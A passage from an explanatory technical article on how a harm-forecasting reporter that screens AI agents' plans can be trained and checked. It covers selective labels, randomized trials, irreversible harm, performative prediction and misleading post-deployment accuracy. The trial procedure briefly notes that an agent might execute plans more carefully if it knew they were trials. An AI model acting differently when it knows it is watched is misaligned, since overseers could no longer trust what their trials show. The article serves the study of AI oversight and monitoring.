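- Safe plans that stay rejected number at most about $M_-/q$ on average. About $1/q$ such plans arrive for each one that runs and corrects the learner, and the learner needs at most $M_-$ corrections.

A larger $q$ increases the second number and reduces the third. Their sum is smallest when $q = \sqrt{M_-/T}$, which gives a total of at most

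$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}.$$

With $M_- = 4$ and 10,000 plans, the learner tries 2% of the plans it would otherwise reject and makes at most $M_+ + 400$ mistakes on average. With a million plans, it tries 0.2% and makes at most $M_+ + 4{,}000$. The second term in the bound grows from 400 to 4,000, but it falls from 4% of the number of plans to 0.4%.

This bound assumes that some rule in $\mathcal H$ classifies every plan correctly, which can't be true if identical-looking plans sometimes cause an outage and sometimes don't. Without that assumption, Raman and colleagues prove that the best possible regret is at most $3\sqrt{L T\ln T}$. The Littlestone dimension $L$ is the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case when it sees every outcome and some rule is always right. If $L$ is infinite, the regret can grow in proportion to $T$, so a team needs a set of rules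 with finite $L$ to rely on the square-root rate.

These results count a harmful execution and a needless rejection as equally bad. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) allows one to be worse than the other. It uses *Thompson sampling*, in which the learner randomly draws one set of model parameters, with more plausible sets more likely to be drawn, and acts as if they were correct. A reporter built this way would occasionally execute doubtful plans but almost never clearly dangerous ones. If a logistic formula with $d$ features describes the risk, the learner's regret, averaged over its initial beliefs, grows no faster than $\sqrt{dT\log T}$.

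For some simple sets of rules, Raman and colleagues give a learner that makes no random choices and at most $1+2\sqrt T$ mistakes. It counts how often it has passed up a plan that would be safe under a rule that could still be correct, and runs such a plan once the count is high enough. Random choices still have a practical advantage, because the team knows the probability of each execution and can use it for inverse probability weighting.

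Choosing the order of the cases can help much more. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) study a learner that can do this. They find that when some rule in the learner's set is always right, the number of mistakes stays constant, grows at most logarithmically with the number of cases, grows roughly as the square root of that number, or grows in proportion to it, depending on the set.

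For example, suppose an agent has proposed 50 changes, one for each number of servers from 1 to 50. A change is safe if it affects at most 10 servers, but the team doesn't know the limit. If the team runs every change it hasn't yet ruled out, it causes 40 outages by starting with the largest and one by starting with the smallest. A company with a backlog of proposals can run the smallest first, but an agent waiting for an answer usually needs a decision on the plan it has just made.

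### Generous at first, then stricter

The policy in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) balances the harm done while learning against the later benefit. It accepts cases readily at first and raises its standard as labels accumulate. The reason is easiest to see in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020), where all cases look alike and each has the same unknown chance $p$ of success.

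In terms of plans, executing a safe one earns $1-c$, executing a harmful one loses $c$, and rejecting a plan earns nothing. Executing therefore pays on average if $p > c$. Each later plan counts for a little less than the one before, by a factor $\gamma$. After $n$ outcomes of which a share $\hat p$ were safe, the value of the best policy is

$$V(n,\hat p) = \max\Big\{\hat p - c + \gamma\Big[\hat p\,V\big(n{+}1,\tfrac{n\hat p+1}{n+1}\big) + (1-\hat p)\,V\big(n{+}1,\tfrac{n\hat p}{n+1}\big)\Big],\; 0\Big\}.$$

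The term $\hat p - c$ is the expected gain or loss from the next plan. The square brackets contain the value of continuing with one more outcome, good or bad, in the record. The zero is the value of rejecting. A rejection adds nothing to the record, so if rejecting is best now, it will be best for every later plan of this kind.

With $c = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, a record of 3 safe plans out of 4 and a record of 75 out of 100 both give an estimate of 75%, so the next plan loses 0.05 on average in either case. But with the short record, two more safe plans would raise the estimate to 83%, and the company could then profit from this kind of plan for a long time. With the long record, it would take 25 safe plans in a row just to reach 80%. Under the formula, the company therefore executes the next plan in the first case and stops in the second. Wei proves that the required share of safe outcomes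 never falls as $n$ grows, and approaches $c$.

A company that records each plan's kind can run a separate policy for each kind. When features take too many values for simple counts, Wei's 2021 paper replaces the counts with a probabilistic classifier and refits it on resampled data. The policy has a drawback that Wei calls "sequence unfairness". Early loan applicants benefit from the looser standard, but with risky plans, early customers bear the extra outages.

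*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) uses decision rules that always keep some exploration. The paper simulates a new bank that wants at least 70% of its loans repaid and initially lends only to applicants above a cut-off credit score. The bank trains a model on the repayments and then lends according to the model. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting decisions were practically useless however much data the bank collected. The paper also proves that a rule that starts too strict never reaches the best rule if no update accepts anyone previously rejected.

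Their remedy is to give every kind of case that actually occurs some chance of acceptance, even if it is small. They reject deciding every case by coin flip, which in criminal justice would mean releasing defendants at random. The policy can always accept cases where the model already predicts success, so that only the doubtful cases depend on chance.

The two approaches differ mainly in whether they count the harm done while learning. Wei's discounted policy counts all of it, and may permanently stop accepting a safe kind of plan if bad luck early on made it look harmful. Kilbertus and colleagues leave this harm out of their objective. Wei also shows that if later cases count as much as earlier ones, the best policies always keep some chance of accepting a plan.

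Stopping for good seems hard to justify for software agents when the harm is repairable, because Wei's model assumes that $p$ never changes, while agents and servers do change. A team could use Wei's threshold for new kinds of plan and then still execute a small random share of plans of the kinds it has rejected.

### What the outcomes cost

If the server company's reviewers record the warning sign, the log shows 10 outages in only 20 runs of plans with the sign, for an estimated risk of 50%. Running 20 more would cause about 10 more outages and reduce the standard error from 11 percentage points to 8. If the acceptable risk is 10%, the company would gain nothing useful, because plans with a 10% risk would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing 10 or more outages in 20 runs.

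Extra runs are more useful for kinds of plan whose record is close to the limit. In the earlier example of 200 kinds of plan, half with a true risk of 5% and half with 25%, a reporter rejected about 98 kinds after 20 runs each, and only seven or eight of these were false alarms. Running every rejected kind another 20 times would cause about 460 harms. Running only the kinds with exactly three harms, the fewest that led to rejection, would cause about 73 harms and still cover about six of the false alarms.

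Harmless runs can also be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If a kind of plan causes harm with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ harmless runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$ this is about 5%, so 300 harmless runs show only that the rate of harm is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The table gives the number of runs needed for other limits.

| Rate of harm to rule out | Harmless runs needed (95% confidence) |
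|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers assume that the runs are independent and resemble the plans the company will execute later. They are all close to $3/p$, so if the true rate is at the limit, a test of this length causes about three harms on average, whatever the limit is. That may be acceptable if the harms are short outages, but not if each one destroys a set of hospital records.

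### How to run the trials

The procedure below is one reasonable way to put these results into practice.

1. **Decide which plans are eligible before drawing any.** Staff must be able to repair the worst plausible harm, and must have tested the repair. If reviewers veto plans after the draw, their unrecorded information biases the sample again.
2. **Set the random rate from a budget of harms.** With 100 eligible plans a month, a cautious risk estimate of 40% and a budget of two outages, the rate is $2/(100\times 0.4) = 5\%$. Kinds of plan near the acceptable limit can get a higher rate, and hopeless ones a lower rate or none.
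3. **Let software make the draw.** The agent should not learn which plans are trials, since it might execute them more carefully than usual.
4. **Limit the damage.** The company can cap the number of servers or customers that a trial affects, keep an engineer on call, and pause all trials after a fixed number of harms. It should fix the stopping rule in advance and allow for it in the analysis, because stopping after a run of harms makes the risk look higher than it is.
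5. **Log the whole draw.** Besides the usual entries for every plan, the log needs the eligibility rule, the exact probability of execution, and the eligible plans that the draw did not select.

The draws may also help reward honest forecasts. But the results apply only to eligible plans run with the safeguards used in the trials.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Under apple-tasting guarantees, the number of harmful executions can grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of plans. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most algorithms with such guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable and rely on trying essentially every behaviour.

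*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies agents that learn to act optimally in the long run. It proves, under an assumption about how difficult the environment is, that for every conceivable event, such an agent eventually either causes the event or loses the ability to cause it. Since the agent's own destruction is one of these events, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

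For irreversible harm, Plaut and colleagues replace the average with the chance of getting through every round. If $\mu_t$ is the chance that the decision in round $t$ avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, the overall chance is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t .$$

An agent whose plans each carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe has only about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000 plans without a catastrophe. To have a 99% chance, it needs an average risk of about one in a million per plan. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

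Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do instead of trying an action. They show that in general an algorithm must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of questions both approach zero. A plan reporter could use its human reviewer as the mentor. The guarantee would then depend on how safe the reviewer is, and the answers would be opinions about what to do rather than observed outcomes.

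### Trying out part of a plan

A team can still observe some outcomes of a dangerous plan by running it in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system where damage doesn't matter, much as Xu and colleagues constructed robot failures in a simulator. The team can learn this way that a script deletes the wrong table or that a new version won't start, but it will miss harm that depends on something the copy lacks. If the company's sandbox doesn't reproduce the other team's half-finished repair, plans with the warning sign may cause outages there only 5% of the time instead of 50%. So a failure in the sandbox is a good reason to reject a plan, but a success is weaker evidence that the plan is safe.

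A reduced-scale trial runs the plan on a small part of the real system. The company might change one server before it changes 100. If each server has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the trial will usually go well, but the full change has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. Some harms appear only at full scale, such as when so many servers restart together that the rest can't handle the traffic, and no number of one-server trials would reveal them.

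Partial execution stops before the irreversible action. In the database move, the agent can copy the data and point the website to the copy, and engineers can compare the copy with the original before they allow the deletion. This would catch an incomplete copy, and the reporter could use the result to update its forecast. But even if every step so far went well, the outcome of the full plan is still unknown, because nobody has observed what happens after the deletion. For example, a forgotten program might still need the old disk.

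## What retraining does when warnings are acted on

A plan that runs to the end in the real system can still produce a misleading label, because people's response to a warning changes the outcome. In another invented case, one kind of plan causes harm half the time. A safeguard cuts the rate to 5%, and reviewers order the safeguard whenever the reporter's forecast is above 20%. The company runs 1,000 of these plans each quarter and then retrains the reporter on that quarter's log.

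| Quarter | Forecast | Reviewers' response | Harms in 1,000 plans | Forecast after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Safeguard | 50 | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | No safeguard | 500 | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | Safeguard | 50 | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | No safeguard | 500 | 50% |

The forecast for the first quarter comes from an older log, made when every plan ran unprotected. After that, the reporter's forecasts alternate between 5% and 50%, and the company averages 275 harms a quarter, compared with 50 if it always used the safeguard. Testing on held-out plans from the same quarter would again miss the problem.

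More data or a better model would not help either. Let $h(r)$ be the rate of harm that follows when the reporter's forecast is $r$:

$$h(r) = \begin{cases} 5\% & \text{if } r > 20\% \\ 50\% & \text{if } r \le 20\%. \end{cases}$$

A *correct forecast* $r$ equals the chance of the outcome once the forecast has been issued and acted on, so it must satisfy $r = h(r)$. Any single number the reporter gives is wrong, because a forecast above 20% lowers the chance to 5%, and a forecast of 20% or less leaves it at 50%. A forecast of 50% is 45 percentage points too high whenever reviewers act on it, even though it is the chance of harm without intervention, which is what they need to know.

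### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

A forecast is *self-defeating* if the response to it makes it wrong, and *self-fulfilling* if the response makes it correct. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

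Warnings about plans can be self-fulfilling too. Suppose a long database move loses data 10% of the time if left alone and 40% of the time if interrupted halfway, and operators interrupt it when the forecast is above 20%. Either 10% or 40% would then be a correct forecast, and retraining keeps whichever one the reporter starts with. A reporter that forecasts 40% matches its log perfectly but causes 300 more losses per 1,000 plans than one that forecasts 10%. A close match between forecasts and outcomes therefore does not prove that the warnings do any good.

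The sociologist Robert Merton made the self-fulfilling prophecy famous in 1948. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, asked whether a public forecast can be correct when people react to it. They showed that a correct forecast exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

In the opening case, the jump at 20% rules out a correct forecast. Suppose reviewers instead protect a share of plans equal to the forecast, such as 30% of plans when the forecast is 30%. Then $h(r) = 50\% - 0.45r$, and the correct forecast is about 34.5%. Retraining converges to it, with forecasts of 50%, 27.5%, 37.6%, 33.1% and so on. But the company ends up less safe than if the reporter had kept forecasting 50%, because reviewers would then have protected half the plans and the rate of harm would have stayed at 27.5%.

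Retraining can also fail to find a correct forecast that exists. Suppose reviewers protect no plans when the forecast is 10% or less, all plans when it is 30% or more, and a steadily rising share in between. The correct forecast is now about 22.3%, but a reporter that starts at 50% still alternates between 5% and 50%.

### Replacing a score that people already use

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed this process for medical risk scores. The first score, $\rho_0$, estimates the chance of an outcome $Y$ given a patient's data $X$. Doctors then see the score and act on it. A second score trained on the new records estimates something else:

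$$\rho_1(X) \approx E\big[\,Y \mid X,\ \mathrm{do}[\rho_0(X)]\,\big],$$

where $\mathrm{do}[\rho_0(X)]$ means that someone computes the old score and passes it on to people who can intervene. In the opening case, the retrained forecast of 5% is true as long as the old reporter keeps giving its 50% warnings. It becomes false when the new reporter replaces the old one.

In one example, a score correctly shows that a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. Analysts then train a new score on the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions. Many of the patients listed as taking the drug had stopped, so the new score underestimates the drug's danger.

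Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score always leads to a stronger intervention and that the response is smooth. They prove that each set of recorded data then has exactly one correct score. They also prove that repeated retraining doesn't converge, unless it starts exactly at that score, if the rate of harm there falls by at least one percentage point for each percentage point added to the score. Instead, the score tends towards a permanent alternation between two values. In the examples above, the rate falls by 0.45 points under the gradual response and by 2.25 points under the steeper one.

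They also construct a case in which each new model would be more accurate than the last if nobody intervened, but performs worse in use. A hospital that compared two versions in use might therefore keep the older, inferior one. The remedies they discuss are to model the interventions explicitly, to control them, or to keep a *hold-out set* of cases for which nobody sees a score. For plans, a hold-out set would show what happens without the reporter's warnings, but reviewers would still add safeguards on their own judgement.

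### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues put these effects into a general framework. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters and $z$ a case, such as a plan together with its outcome. The *distribution map* $\mathcal D(\theta)$ gives the distribution of cases that arises when people use the model $\theta$. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on a case. Four definitions follow:

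- *Performative risk* is a model's average loss on the cases that arise from its own use, $\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$.
- A *performatively optimal* model $\theta_{PO}$ has the lowest performative risk of all models.
- A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data that arise from its own use, $\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$. Retraining returns the same model.
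- *Repeated risk minimisation* is retraining on the latest data each time, $\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$.

Their convergence theorem needs a limit on how strongly the data respond to the model. The distribution map is *$\varepsilon$-sensitive* if

$$W_1\big(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2$$

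for any two models. Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. The theorem also needs a loss whose gradient changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the data or the parameters do, and which curves upward in $\theta$ at a rate of at least $\gamma$. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$, there is a single stable model and each retraining brings the parameters closer to it:

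$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_{PS}\rVert_2 \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\rVert_2 .$$

For a reporter that gives one number and is trained with squared-error loss, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so only $\varepsilon$ matters. The gradual response has $\varepsilon = 0.45$, so the error shrinks by more than half at each retraining, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the steeper response, which has $\varepsilon = 2.25$.

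A threshold has no finite $\varepsilon$. Raising the forecast from 20% to 20.1% changes the rate of harm by 45 percentage points, 450 times the change in the forecast. Raising it to only 20.01% changes the rate of harm by the same amount, now 4,500 times the change in the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. They also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing.

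Thresholds are common in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin's public schools, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Actual graduation rates jump at that cutoff.

Requiring the loss to curve upward in the model's parameters also excludes most neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead requires the loss to curve upward in the predictions, as squared error does. The trade-off is that the data must respond smoothly to the predictions under a stricter measure of distance. This makes the theory relevant to more kinds of reporter, but does not help when reviewers act at a threshold.

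### The lowest loss can go to a wrong forecast

A stable model isn't always the one with the lowest loss. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin has a visible feature $X$, equal to 1 or −1, and the prediction itself affects how the coin lands:

$$P(Y=1\mid X) = \tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X .$$

The model forecasts $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and its loss is squared error. If predictions had no effect, the best $\theta$ would be $\mu$. With the effect, the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table gives the results for $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

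| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast when $X=1$ | True chance when $X=1$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the effect | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.183 |

Retraining moves $\theta$ from 0.2 to 0.24, then 0.248, and on towards 0.25, where the forecast is correct. The optimal model's forecast is too high, but its loss is lower than at 0.25. A more extreme forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. For the optimal model, this lowers the loss by more than the exaggeration raises it.

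In the opening case, too, the lowest loss goes to a forecast slightly above 20%, just high enough to make reviewers use the safeguard. The outcome is then easy to predict. But the forecast matches neither the 50% risk without the safeguard nor the 5% risk with it. So a low loss after deployment is not enough to show that a reporter is telling reviewers the truth, which matters for how a team rewards forecasts.

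Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if people respond only weakly to the forecasts. The distance between them is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The response is not weak when a warning determines whether a plan is protected.

### Stability without smoothness

In 2026, Farina and Perdomo removed the requirement of a smooth response by redefining a solution as a collection of models, from which the decision-maker draws one at random for each case. The collection is stable if no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the resulting data. They prove that the models produced by any *no-regret* algorithm form a stable collection, however people respond. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Retraining on all past data,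 instead of only the latest, has no regret when the loss curves upward enough.

The opening case shows how useful this kind of stability is. Suppose the company starts from 1,000 unprotected plans with a 50% rate of harm and always retrains on its whole log. The forecasts are 50%, 27.5%, 20%, 27.5%, 23%, 20% and so on. Reviewers drop the safeguard each time the forecast reaches 20%, which is one quarter in three. The forecast settles close to 20%, which is also the long-run rate of harm.

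That is better than the 27.5% of the original cycle, but four times the rate with constant protection. The 20% comes from the reviewers' threshold, not from the plans. If reviewers acted at 10%, the forecast would settle at 10%. The theorem rules out runaway retraining, but a settled forecast does not measure how dangerous the plans are.

Another practical limit is the number of models the company must deploy. Under the earlier guarantee, this number grows as a power of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable gap from perfect stability. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo show that for convex losses, roughly $d\log(1/\delta)$ deployments are enough for a model with $d$ parameters. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when $\delta$ is small. A small model therefore needs far fewer deployments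 than under the earlier guarantee, but a network with millions of parameters would still need far too many.

The same paper shows that if the response is smooth and $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma \le 1$, averaging the parameters of the random collection of models that its new method finds gives a single stable model. This holds even when the ratio is exactly 1, a case that earlier convergence results did not cover. When the ratio is clearly above 1, finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable even if one exists.

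### A separate forecast for each response

In the opening case, the company's full log contains both protected and unprotected quarters, which is enough to estimate both risks. The reporter blends them only because it must give one number. It could instead give a *conditional forecast*, a set of forecasts with one for each action that might be taken in response. Here the forecasts would be 50% without the safeguard and 5% with it. Reviewers would see the 50% and order the safeguard, harm would follow in 5% of cases, as forecast, and retraining would change neither number.

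Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when this is possible. Let $F$ be the forecast, $A$ the action taken and $Y$ the outcome. A conditional forecast is well defined if the chance of the outcome, given the action, doesn't depend on what the forecast was:

$$P(Y\mid A,\mathrm{do}(F)) = P(Y\mid A).$$

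By their Theorem 1, a causal diagram alone guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if $A$ separates $F$ from $Y$ in the diagram. This separation holds when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. Without it, a correct forecast may still exist in a particular case.

For plans, the condition can fail in two ways. One is that a warning may affect the outcome through something missing from the list of actions. If an engineer watches a plan more closely after a high forecast, a plan recorded as "no safeguard" gets more supervision after a warning than it would without one. The team can fix this by recording close supervision as a separate action.

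Information that reviewers use but don't record is harder to correct for. Suppose reviewers have unrecorded worries about 200 of 1,000 plans. With a backup, 20% of those 200 would lose data, compared with 2% of the other 800. When the forecast is high, reviewers back up all 1,000, and 56 of them, or 5.6%, lose data. When the forecast is low, they back up only the 200 that worry them, and 20% of those lose data. The rate of data loss among backed-up plans therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast affects only which plans are backed up. Recording the worries or assigning backups at random would solve this.

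A forecast about one plan can also affect another plan. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses schools where extra help for one student can leave less for the next. Similarly, if a company has one engineer on call, a warning about one plan can leave another without protection. The forecast for the second plan would then have to include whether the engineer is available.

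### Only the chosen branch gets a label

Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast *observationally correct* if it is right for every action that has some chance of being taken after the forecast, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right for the actions that will never be taken.

In the opening case, reviewers always use the safeguard when they see the predicted 50% risk without it. Each quarter, the logged outcomes then match the predicted 5% risk with the safeguard but provide no new evidence about the risk without it. If the true risk without the safeguard were only 10%, or fell to 10% after a software update, the reporter would still be observationally correct and the company would keep paying for protection it might not need.

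The performative problem has thus become one of selective labels. Labels are missing both for plans that nobody executed and for executed plans under the safeguards that nobody chose. The methods for missing outcomes and their conditions apply again, with the choice of safeguard in place of the choice to execute.

Boeken and colleagues prove that, with overlap, a single retraining gives a conditional forecast that is correct, stable and optimal, even if actions don't respond smoothly to the forecast. Overlap means that every action keeps some chance of being taken whatever the forecast. The result also assumes that the chance of harm given the action doesn't depend on the forecast, that there are enough data, and that the model can represent the true risks.

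If the company leaves a random 2% of these plans unprotected, it can expect 59 harms a quarter, about 49 among the 980 protected plans and 10 among the 20 unprotected ones. That is nine more than with constant protection, but far below the cycle's average of 275. Twenty runs give a rough estimate of the unprotected risk, which improves as data from more quarters accumulate. If the safeguard is a backup, logging whether anyone had to restore it may make the unprotected runs unnecessary.

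Without random variation in the forecasts, the data may not show the forecasts' effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that when all forecasts come from one fixed model, cases with the same features always get the same forecast. An analyst then can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of those features. A log with a single version of the reporter and a fixed threshold has this problem, however many plans it contains.

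Selective labels can also lead retraining away from the best model when predictions have no effect on outcomes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with two groups of loan applicants, one with 90% of the people and one with 10%. Everyone would repay. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, which ranges from 0 to some maximum. Raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for the small group and decreases it for the large one. With labels for everyone, the best value is 0. But at any positive value the lender accepts only the small group, whose members all repay, and retraining on those repayments pushes $\theta$ to its maximum.

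Their remedy uses bounds on the missing labels. For each rejected case, the lender states a range from $l(X)$ to $u(X)$ for the chance of a good outcome, and the training loss allows for the worst value in that range. Let $O=1$ if the label is observed and $0$ otherwise. For a simple logistic model whose inputs have length at most $R$, one round of this training differs from training on all labels by at most

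$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\,E\big[(1-O)\,(u(X)-l(X))\big].$$

The server company rejected 22% of its plans. If it knows nothing about their risk, the expectation is 0.22. If it can justify placing their risk between 30% and 60%, the expectation falls to 0.22 × 0.30 = 0.066. The method may not converge to a single model, but if retraining with complete labels would converge, the method stays within a bounded distance of the stable model.

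In simulated lending, Valdrighi and colleagues' method performed almost as well as retraining with every label. Evidence in this field usually comes from such simulations. Kehrenberg and colleagues found few real-world experiments, because each one requires deploying a model and waiting, sometimes for years, for people to respond. Medicine has some of the best evidence from deployed models, since hospitals have used risk scores long enough to see how staff react to them.

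## Checking a harm predictor after people begin to act on it

Hospitals usually check a risk model by comparing its predictions with what later happens to patients. Once doctors act on the predictions, this check can mislead, because the model can look less accurate than before when its use saves patients and more accurate when its use harms them.

### When accuracy rises and outcomes get worse

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce side effects, the hospital decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these tumours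 respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefit.

Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. When the hospital starts using the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. AUROC rises because the extra deaths are all in the group for which the model already predicted worse survival, which widens the survival gap between the two groups.

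A useful plan reporter can show the opposite pattern. Suppose an agent proposes 500 complex plans, of which 40% would cause harm without a safeguard, and 500 simple ones, of which 10% would. The reporter forecasts exactly these risks, and its AUROC on unprotected plans is 0.70. The company then orders a backup for every complex plan, which cuts their risk to 5%. Harms fall from 250 to 75, and the AUROC falls to 0.41, worse than guessing. If operators instead respond to the warnings by interrupting complex plans halfway, and this raises their risk to 60%, harms rise to 350 and the AUROC rises to 0.77.

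Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUROC reveals whether a model did good or harm. In their set-up, each case has one feature $x$, which is 0 or 1. The earlier policy $\pi_0$ treated everyone or no one. The new policy treats a case only if the model's prediction $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\pi_f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) > \lambda \\ 0 & \text{if } f(x) \le \lambda. \end{cases}$$

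If the new policy treats one group and not the other, treatment has changed for exactly one of them. The AUROC rises if that group's outcomes moved further from the other group's in the direction the model predicted, and falls if they moved the other way. Anyone who knows which group's treatment changed can therefore tell from the change in AUROC whether that group's outcomes got better or worse.

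| Whom the new policy treats | Earlier policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a high risk of harm | Treat no one | The model's use did harm | The model's use did good |
| Cases with a high risk of harm | Treat everyone | Good | Harm |
| Cases with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Good |
| Cases with a good outlook | Treat no one | Good | Harm |

The backups for complex plans are an example of the first row, and the radiotherapy is an example of the third. The second row applies to a company that used to protect every plan and now protects only the risky ones. If its reporter's AUROC falls, the simple plans are doing worse without protection.

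These results don't depend on the model's accuracy on old data, so good test scores before launch don't rule out harm. In the researchers' numerical experiments, harmful uses of a model sometimes raised its AUROC by more than 0.1, even with ordinary treatment effects.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are restrictive. They assume a binary feature, a constant earlier policy, and the same mix of cases before and after deployment. A plan reporter reads many features, and reviewers usually protect some plans before it is deployed, so a change in AUROC doesn't show whether outcomes improved or worsened. The researchers recommend the table only for judging whether a model already in use may have done harm, and would test a new model in a randomised trial.

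### A perfect match can mean that nothing changed

A model is *calibrated* if harm follows in 40% of the cases to which it gives a 40% risk, and likewise for every other forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes. If its forecasts match the outcomes both before and after deployment, the outcomes have stayed the same. For each group, either the model did not change who got the treatment, or the treatment had no effect.

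The proof relies on the two groups having different forecasts. With many features, different groups can share a forecast, and changes in their risk can cancel out. Suppose two equally common kinds of plan both have a 40% forecast, and the response to the warning lowers the risk of one kind to 20% and raises the risk of the other to 60%. The reporter still looks calibrated at 40%, so a team needs to check each kind of plan separately. The result also applies only to a single forecast per case. If the reporter instead gives a forecast for each possible action, those forecasts can stay calibrated while reviewers use them to prevent harm.

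### How badly an unchanged model can appear to fail

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured the apparent loss of accuracy by altering the records behind a published hospital model. When the model flagged an untreated patient, they changed the record to "treated" with a set probability, the intervention frequency. If that patient had suffered the bad outcome, they then erased the outcome with a second probability, the intervention's effectiveness.

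The model and its predictions stayed the same, but as both probabilities approached 1, its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. The area under its precision-recall curve, which depends heavily on how many alerts are correct, fell from 0.36 to 0.00. The AUROC can drop so far below 0.5 because successful treatment prevents bad outcomes among patients with high scores but not among those with low scores.

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that estimates how often the alerts would have been right if nobody had seen them. Let $A$ mean that the model raised an alert, $H$ that harm occurred, and $H^0$ that harm would have occurred without the model. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the overall rate of harm that the model caused, which is negative if it prevented harm. Then

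$$P(H^0\mid A) = P(H\mid A) - \frac{\Delta}{P(A)} .$$

To estimate $\Delta$, they multiply the treatment's average effect on treated patients by the share of patients treated, then subtract the same product for the period before deployment. In the example with 500 complex plans, the backup lowers risk by 35 percentage points in the plans that get it. Half of all plans now get a backup and none did before, so $\Delta$ is −17.5 points. Recorded harm among warned plans is 5%, and the correction raises it to the right figure, 5% + 17.5%/0.5 = 40%.

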